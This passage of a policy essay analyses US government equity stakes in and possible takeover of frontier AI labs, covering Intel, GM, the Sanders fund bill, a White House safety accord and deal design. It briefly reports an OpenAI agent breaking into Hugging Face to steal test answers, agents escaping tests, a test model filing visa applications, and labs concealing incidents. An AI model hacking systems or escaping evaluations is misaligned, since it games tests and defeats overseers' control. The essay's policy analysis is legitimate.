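Shareholders make money from dividends or a rise in the share price. Most shares also carry votes on directors and mergers. A large shareholder can often negotiate a seat on the board, which sees internal plans and chooses the chief executive. A golden share can give its holder power even if it is worth almost nothing as an investment. Thierer points out in his R Street Institute essay that the Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

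A 5% stake without votes would give the government a financial interest in a lab's success but no say in its decisions. Adding votes would change little at a lab like OpenAI, whose nonprofit appoints the entire board. At a company with one vote per share, a majority stake can amount to a takeover, because the government could elect directors who would replace the chief executive and accept the Pentagon's terms.

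### Intel and General Motors

The government got its stake in the chipmaker Intel by withholding grant money. The Biden administration had awarded Intel billions of dollars in grants for chip factories, and the Trump administration stopped paying them. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. They met four days later. The following week a Commerce Department official told Intel's finance chief not to make "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to board minutes quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). The official said the board could refuse, but he couldn't predict the consequences.

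Within days the board agreed to give up 9.9% of the company in return for $8.9 billion of the grants. A shareholder is suing the directors for giving in. Intel's lawyers reply that some negotiation did take place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*

Intel was easy to pressure because it badly needed cash. Anthropic would be much harder to pressure this way because it has plenty of cash and few government contracts. Rivalry with China also helped officials pressure Intel, since Trump attacked its CEO, Lip-Bu Tan, over his Chinese investments.

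The government's stake in Intel gives it little formal control. The Commerce Department has no board seat and must normally vote as Intel's directors recommend, though it can vote freely on proposals that would damage Intel's relationship with the government, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). It also holds warrants that let it buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-making business. The warrants discourage Intel from selling that business, because a sale would let the government buy many more shares, probably at a discount.

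In practice the government has more influence than these terms suggest. In August 2026 Tan called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). Companies often consult their largest shareholder, but the government, unlike most large shareholders, can also restrict a company's exports.

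The investment has been profitable but volatile. The Los Angeles Times column values it at $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, down from $61.7 billion at the end of June. Both figures include 159 million shares that Intel releases only as the government pays it for a defence chip programme. By late September Intel had released about 24 million of them, according to Kasanmascheff in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. Without the rest, the December figure would be nearer $19 billion.

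General Motors is the best-known modern case of majority government ownership. In 2009 the Treasury put about $50 billion into the failing carmaker and received 61% of the reorganised company. The Obama administration had already made the chief executive resign, and it had the right to name most of the first directors. It then promised to leave daily management alone and vote only on major questions. But when GM tried to close many of its dealerships, Congress passed a law that let the dealers go to arbitration, and the company offered to take back more than 600 of them. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013 and lost about $11 billion overall.

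GM faced liquidation without a rescue, so its managers had a strong reason to cooperate. The case is therefore useful for planning the rescue of a bankrupt lab, but it is a poor guide to taking over one that is growing tenfold a year.

### Trump, Altman and the 5% proposal

On 5 June 2026, Trump told reporters that government stakes in AI companies would almost be a partnership with the American public and that he would look into the idea, according to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan. Trump did not specify the stakes' size, price or voting rights. A month earlier, he had said he should have asked Intel for more.

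Sam Altman had been suggesting a government stake to officials well before that, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that under Altman's proposal, each leading American lab would give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion, Ziady (2026) calculates in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. That is roughly $125 for each American, or about $6 a year if the fund paid out 5% of its value annually.

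The talks were at an early stage and had produced no agreement by mid-July. Other labs hadn't said they would join, and a deal might need an act of Congress. It was unclear whether the shares would carry voting rights, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026). OpenAI would gain some goodwill from officials who had just delayed one of its models.

### The Sanders bill

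The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, would require any company earning more than $200 million a year from AI to issue new shares until a public fund owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, halving every existing owner's percentage. It would also have to give the fund one share for every share it later gave an employee. The bill covers chips, data centres and advanced robots as well as AI models.

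The fund would get half of each class of share. At Anthropic, that would presumably include half of the special shares that let a trust choose most of the directors. Half the votes is enough to block any decision that needs a majority, and would often be enough to win. If the owners of a fifth of the other shares didn't vote, for example, the fund would cast about 56% of the votes. A company that handed over too few shares would owe a penalty that raised the fund's holding to 60%.

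Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners' representatives on company boards could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. The arrangement would be close to a takeover of the whole industry, although private investors would keep half the value.

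The bill would also give companies only 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Google and Meta would have to reorganise at the same time as the other labs were changing owners. This kind of industry-wide disruption would erase most of the United States' lead over China.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. That would take about $350 billion in cash annually. Under the bill, these payments wouldn't require the fund to sell its shares, but young AI companies rarely pay dividends, so it's hard to see where the money would come from.

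Mollenkamp (2026) notes in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Sanders could then reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. Trump could still veto it, and the companies would argue in court that a tax of half their shares was a seizure that required compensation.

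### Arguments for and against public ownership

The case for sharing AI companies' wealth doesn't depend on competition with China. The senator argues that these companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, so the public should own part of the result. Lichtenberg replies that many of them lose money, and OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. That is a good objection to buying shares but a weaker one to receiving them free, because the public would not have paid for them. The losses are also a reason to prefer shares to a tax on profits, since companies without profits would owe nothing.

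Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) share the senator's aims but dislike his method. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, they argue that a government that owns AI shares will want them to rise, and so will be tempted to weaken regulation and suppress competition. They think Norway's dependence on its oil companies has held back its climate policy. They would instead tax data centres' energy use, which raises money whether or not a lab is profitable, and have public institutions build competing models. They admit that their example, the Swiss public model Apertus, doesn't seriously compete with the best private models on performance. A model that far behind would do little to make a frontier lab more careful.

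The argument for democratic control is partly about safety. The senator wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, and is appalled that an Anthropic researcher can put the chance of it killing everyone within a decade above 10% and keep building it. He suggests using the Defense Production Act to seize the companies, although the act no longer allows the government to requisition property. He also objects to the labs' growing role in the security state, but if the executive branch confiscated the labs, the security state would control them directly.

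Thierer mainly objects that officials would start choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and that labs would compete to please them instead of customers. Because AI models also supply information, he fears that a government with influence over them would use that influence against its critics. Kalash would reduce these dangers by keeping the shares in a separate fund with no power over models' outputs, and by giving the companies no protection from competition or liability law. This proposal answers much of Thierer's case, but only by giving up the democratic control that the senator wants.

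The senator's answer is an independent commission whose members the president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Federal law gave members of the Federal Trade Commission the same protection, but Trump dismissed two of them in 2025. Supporters of the bill therefore risk giving a president they distrust control over half the votes at every frontier lab.

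The case for a rescue applies only if investors stop funding the labs, and Anthropic's record share sale showed that they are still willing to invest for now. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would turn a failed OpenAI or Anthropic into something like a national laboratory and run its computers as a public utility. They would pay researchers civil-service salaries and let those who were dissatisfied leave, which many probably would if another lab was still hiring. The senator's bill would forbid the fund to bail out a failing AI company, though Congress could fund a bailout another way.

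Foreign customers might trust a partly state-owned lab less. Intel, which made 76% of its sales outside the United States at the time, warned investors that government ownership could expose it to foreign subsidy laws. But for a foreign bank using an American model, the biggest danger is that Washington will cut off its access, which the Fable restriction showed Washington can do without owning any shares. A passive 5% stake would add little to that worry, though a stake with half the votes would add a lot. Critics also told The Center Square that the senator's bill would drive companies abroad. The bill would still tax many companies that moved as if they were American, but it couldn't make investors start new companies in the United States.

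### What voters think

Support for public ownership depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 69% of Americans in June 2026 supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the public. Among Republicans, support was 59%, or 48% when the question mentioned Senator Sanders. But Wilkins reports that in a July CNBC poll, only 19% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, while 49% thought it inappropriate and the rest were unsure. People seem to like the idea of a public fund much more than government ownership, even if the same officials would choose who ran the fund.

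Neither poll asked about a full takeover. The nearest evidence is in the People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), which reports that far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. According to *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), when Verasight offered people seven AI policies in July, they most often chose a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay for a dividend, which would give them money without public ownership.

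### How a stake changes the threat

Support from both left and right could reduce the political damage from a takeover, which is part of K in the formula for a credible threat. In the earlier example, the middling seizure was worth 17 to the government, compared with 20 for leaving the lab alone. Halving K from 10 to 5 would raise the seizure's value to 22 and make the threat credible. But that example assumed a 60% chance that the seizure would survive in court. At 30%, the highest chance that seems realistic under current law, the seizure would be worth only 1 even with the lower K. Political support therefore matters most if it persuades Congress to authorise a takeover.

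A stake that a lab gives willingly makes a takeover less attractive, as high taxes do in Shotts's model. If the stake were worth 5 to the government, leaving the lab in private hands would be worth 25 instead of 20, and the threat of a takeover would be empty again.

A nonvoting public stake protects an AI company best against a government that wants money or whose voters resent AI fortunes. It wouldn't have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because it wouldn't have removed either of the company's two restrictions. It would have made punishing the company slightly more expensive. With Anthropic valued at $1.4 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $70 billion, so a boycott that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the public $7 billion. That loss might not have deterred an official angry enough to order the boycott.

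A lab that gave up a 5% stake would also have to worry about further government requests. Intel warned its shareholders that its agreement binds only the Commerce Department, that no other part of the government has promised to support it, and that the department can change the terms on its own to comply with future federal laws.

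## What a negotiated deal can contain and whether it would hold

Intel's warning applies to any deal between a lab and the US government, because the officials who sign it can't commit every agency, Congress or the next president to it. A deal will last only if each side continues to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it, even as the models improve.

### What each side can offer

The last column of the table shows how easily each side could withdraw what it gave.

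| From | Term | What the other side gains | How easily the giver can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Power and permits | Data centres that open sooner | Hard once a site is running |
| State | Chips | Priority for scarce hardware | Easy |
| State | Protection against spies | Secret warnings, staff vetting, expert testers | Easy, though the lab keeps what it learned |
| State | Classified work | Influence over military uses | Easy |
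| State | Legal protection | Freedom to share incident data and plan safety jointly | Hard if it is in a statute |
| State | Purchases | Steady income | Easy |
| Lab | Early access | Time to find dangers before release | Easy for the next model |
| Lab | Assured military use | No sudden refusals or withdrawal | Hard if the military runs its own copy |
| Lab | Security standards | Less risk of theft | Easy to neglect quietly |
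| Lab | Inspection | Facts about models and safeguards | Easy, though inspectors remember what they saw |
| Lab | Limits on release | A say in who gets a model | Easy, and a public release of weights is permanent |

The administration and AI companies have already started making deals over electricity. Under a pledge that Amazon and other companies signed in March 2026, AI companies pay for grid upgrades and the administration encourages them to build their own power stations, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

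Legal protection may be worth more to a lab than government purchases, which supply less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Competitors who agree to develop AI more carefully can look like a cartel. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits against AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A formal voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would give the companies a defence against such suits. A 2015 law also protects businesses that share information about cyberattacks, but it expires in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

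Labs also want the government to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules, which no lab can do alone. After an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal the answers to a test, Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted this because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals.

### Security that a lab can't buy

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. It also warns that a physical attack costing a few tens of thousands of dollars could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. Many replacement parts come from China. The report recommends that the government help plan security before construction starts, because adding it afterwards is slow and expensive.

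In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, counted 38 ways to attack a lab's weights and described five levels of protection. A lab can do a lot by itself, such as keeping the weights on a few machines and giving fewer people access to them. The fifth level should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Those agencies employ people who carry out such operations themselves, and they know which lab employees a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit.

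A deal could divide security work between a lab and the government, as the US does for nuclear power plants. Plant owners pay for guards who can repel a defined level of attack, but federal rules don't require owners to defend against an enemy state. Similarly, a lab could be responsible for protecting itself against criminals and careless staff, while the government defended it against Chinese intelligence.

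But the same help would make a later takeover easier, since officials would learn where the weights are and which employees matter. The earlier middling seizure was worth 17 to the government, compared with 20 for leaving the lab alone. If inside knowledge raised the share of capability that survived from 70% to 80% and cut the disruption from five months to three, the takeover would be worth 29. That assumes a 60% chance that the takeover survives in court. At 30%, about the highest chance under current law, it would be worth only 5. A lab can therefore accept quite intrusive help while the courts protect it, provided that the officials can't copy the weights, since no judge could reliably undo that.

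### Four designs

An ordinary contract is the quickest arrangement. It covers particular uses of particular models, and federal agencies can usually end one at their convenience, paying for work already done but not for lost profits. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, a contract of this kind, let both sides try working together without committing much, but neither had much to lose when they disagreed about two restrictions.

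A regulated contractor stays private but accepts much more supervision. It might vet anyone who handles its model weights, limit foreign ownership and have government inspectors permanently on site, as nuclear plants do. Anthropic already had a top-secret facility clearance. If the clearance rules covered only the weights and classified projects, most of the lab's work would still be open to foreign researchers.

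A public-private partnership would go further by combining government money and sites with companies' staff and methods. In July 2025 the researcher Haydn Belfield proposed one in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together. Belfield argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than a project led by large technology companies or a single state. It would need willing companies, because it would depend on the know-how of people who could resign. Allied governments would have a reason to object if the US government tried to take over the project.

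*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* deals with the last design, a merged national project. The project's founding law could list forbidden uses, let safety staff stop a training run, and require two separate offices to agree before anyone used or copied the weights. An inspector could report to Congress. These protections would have to replace the checks that competitors and independent owners provide now, and a president who controlled the appointments might weaken them all at once. The merger might also provoke China into a similar merger.

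The regulated contractor arrangement seems to fit the government's requests best. It allows inspection and better security without stopping competition between labs. It wouldn't by itself settle a dispute over autonomous weapons, so the contract would still have to specify which uses the lab could refuse and how much notice it must give before withdrawing a model.

### The White House accord

The closest thing to an industry-wide deal is the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump signed with six executives on 29 September 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

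Zuckerberg wrote the first draft. The week before, he had discussed AI regulation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relays reporting from Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). Zuckerberg then sent a proposal to other executives, and Huang helped win them over.

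Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. It sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
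- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord adds that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and that the signatories are committed to them whether or not the law requires them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight (Eastland 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It contains no penalties, and it has no common auditor or testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Some signatories were already doing parts of what they promised (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Amodei said on the day that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".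 The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Amazon and Microsoft run many of the computers that the labs rely on.

A company's promise may be enforceable indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission might treat breaking it as deception, and Anthropic's new shareholders could sue over false statements about the company's safety work. Vague wording would make either case difficult, since a company can describe almost any monitoring as robust.

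The accord leaves out most of what the Pentagon and Anthropic fought about. None of its four layers covers military use, early government access or protecting model weights from theft. All the specific duties fall on the companies, and the government promises them no permits, security help or restraint, so the accord is closer to an industry code signed by the president than to an exchange between a lab and the state.

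On 3 December the administration announced the accord's first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but only "will aim to" meet that date for the board committee's first review, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors have no deadline to finish their work, but by February outsiders should at least be able to see whether the companies hired them.

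### The Super Intelligence Force

A task force that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force is now responsible for the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

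Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to produce a report. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. It should cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation, among other subjects, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under the charter, the force will reportedly also consider whether the law should make labs tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get round their safeguards.

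By early December the task force had produced some procedures but no rules. Michael is designing a system for labs to report incidents, while Kupor is responsible for critical infrastructure and Ferguson for law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. David Sacks is leading a separate study of AI risks by the president's science advisers. In November the task force discussed national standards for reporting incidents, and in December it agreed on the dates for the accord. The Justice Department has also set up its own task force, which will be the department's contact with Clayton's task force and will recommend enforcement priorities, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

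The force's members include Ferguson, whose commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI; Michael, who has threatened uncooperative labs with export controls; and Hegseth. Because of who its members are, labs can expect its promises to carry some weight inside the administration, but they are also being asked to confide in the people best placed to punish them. In October, the force's leaders warned labs that they wouldn't tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

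Democrats have a different objection. Representative Lori Trahan said the plan lacked authorization from Congress, so it may not outlast the people running it.

### Why either side might break its word

The government can ask for more once it has access. Under its own terms, the June order on reviews could not be used to create compulsory licences, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) concluded that any regulation would have to come from Congress. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to require a licence for Fable 5. This didn't break the order's wording, but a lab that had read the order as a promise of restraint would have been mistaken.

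Governments also change their minds under pressure from industry. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), national security officials had wanted the 90-day review, but Sacks secured the shorter window and the ban on compulsory licensing after leaving his White House post. A lab that had prepared for a 90-day review would have gained nothing from doing so.

Elections are even harder to plan for. President Biden obtained voluntary promises from leading AI companies in 2023. In *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), his White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. He issued an executive order that autumn, which Trump scrapped on his first day back in office (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*). The next president could scrap the accord just as easily in January 2029.

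Labs can cheat in ways that are harder to detect. OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of tests, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found out. In the July case, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and gone to the police before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Incompetence may explain some of these delays, but the government can't easily distinguish it from concealment. A lab could also hand over a weaker model for review while its own researchers used a stronger one, or hire an auditor known for leniency.

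### What could make the promises hold

A statute is the most durable remedy, because a president can't cancel it alone. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring. To solve the problem on both sides, a law would have to restrain the government as well as the labs. For example, it could let officials test a model but forbid them to keep a copy or use the results in a contract dispute. But Trump would have to sign it, and so far he has resisted regulation.

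Courts can enforce some promises by the government. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting the buyers use favourable accounting. Congress banned that accounting in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promise. The banks could claim money, but the new law remained in force. A lab with a clear contract might similarly win damages after losing control of its model. That possibility would make the government consider the cost, but it would not guarantee that the lab got the model back.

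Staged exchange reduces what either side can gain by cheating. Suppose a deal leaves the government 3 units better off each month than it would be without one, and breaking the deal would gain it 30 at once. Ignoring other penalties, the government should keep the deal only if it expects more than ten further months of benefit. If the lab hands over a tenth as much at each stage, the government can never gain more than 3 by cheating, so it needs to expect only slightly more than one further month of benefit. The lab could cheat too, so the government should also deliver permits and security help in instalments.

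A deal carried out in stages works best when there is always another stage. New models provide one, because a government that cheats over the current model may lose early access to the next. But a model that could improve itself without the lab's staff would be the last stage, and whoever held it would have little reason to keep cooperating. A deal therefore has to settle who will have custody of such a model before anyone builds it.

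Audits make cheating easier to detect, if auditors can report bad news without being punished for it. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careful ones don't lose work to careless competitors. California has passed laws that set up a way to validate AI auditors. Another obstacle is that officials have been suspicious of safety evaluators, according to Eastland, because many have ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. The two sides could choose auditors jointly, and the auditors could check both the lab's safeguards and the government's use of its access.

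Having several competing suppliers keeps the government from depending on one company, which weakens the case for a takeover. It gives an individual lab less protection. OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic, so officials could punish one lab and still have access to frontier AI. If the law set the same minimum terms for all labs, the government would find it harder to reward whichever one conceded most.

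### A deal compared with a takeover

| | Negotiated deal | Hostile takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for access, years for the best security | Hours for the weights, then a court fight |
| Capability retained | Nearly all | Depends on how many staff stay |
| Security | The lab must cooperate, but few outsiders need access | Officials can give orders, but many newcomers need access |
| Accountability | Contracts and courts, if the terms are public | Congress and inspectors, if secrecy allows |
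| Abuse of power | Misuse usually needs both sides | One chain of command |

A takeover is faster than a deal only if the government mainly wants the existing model. To build the next model, the government needs the lab's staff, and a deal keeps them at work. In an emergency, a lab might also agree to help within a day, as long as the two sides had already arranged clearances and secure computers.

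It is less clear whether a deal or a takeover would better protect the model weights. A deal probably would in the first months, because new government owners would still be learning the systems just when spies had the most to gain from the confusion. After that, it depends on whether the lab honestly meets its obligations. A lab may refuse precautions that slow its research, whereas a government owner could impose them.

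Negotiated deals can weaken accountability. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a process between officials and companies whose details remain largely confidential. Voters can't judge terms they don't know about, and executives negotiating in private may give away other people's privacy to protect their own business. Publishing the main terms, with technical secrets removed, would address much of this. A takeover would put elected officials formally in charge, but classified work could hide even more from the public.

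A deal also leaves the lab a private company that can refuse government requests, which may hinder a legitimate military request but may also stop an illegal one. This protection disappears if the lab and the president want the same thing, so a deal should specify uses of AI that neither can authorise alone, such as targeting political opponents.

### When a threat helps

A threat can improve a deal when the demand is specific, the lab can show that it has complied, and the penalty then stops. The June restriction roughly met these conditions. Anthropic promised early access and help with testing, and Fable returned after 19 days. The threat was crude, and Anthropic had been willing to cooperate on reviews anyway, but the restriction ended on terms both sides could accept.

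The February threat was much less suited to getting a deal. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop two limits it considered essential, and conceding would have given the company no assurance against further demands. For these reasons, even a fully credible threat would have had trouble producing a deal.

Threats do the most harm where the government needs information, because the same fear that leads a lab to make a concession can also lead it to conceal an accident. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab thinks reporting a dangerous incident carries the same 5% chance of a takeover as refusing did in the earlier example, an expected loss of 10. If it hides the incident and somebody finds out, it faces the same loss of 10 plus another 10 in penalties. With a 30% chance of discovery, the expected loss from hiding is only 6, so the lab keeps quiet.

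If auditors raised the chance of discovery to 60%, the expected loss from hiding would rise to 12, and the lab would report. The lab would also report if it believed a government promise not to use reports as grounds for a takeover. There is a precedent in aviation, where American pilots report safety problems to NASA instead of the regulator that could suspend their licences. By contrast, Michael is designing the AI labs' reporting system and has also threatened uncooperative labs with export controls. The government could keep both the threat and the reporting system, but it would do better to put different people in charge of each.
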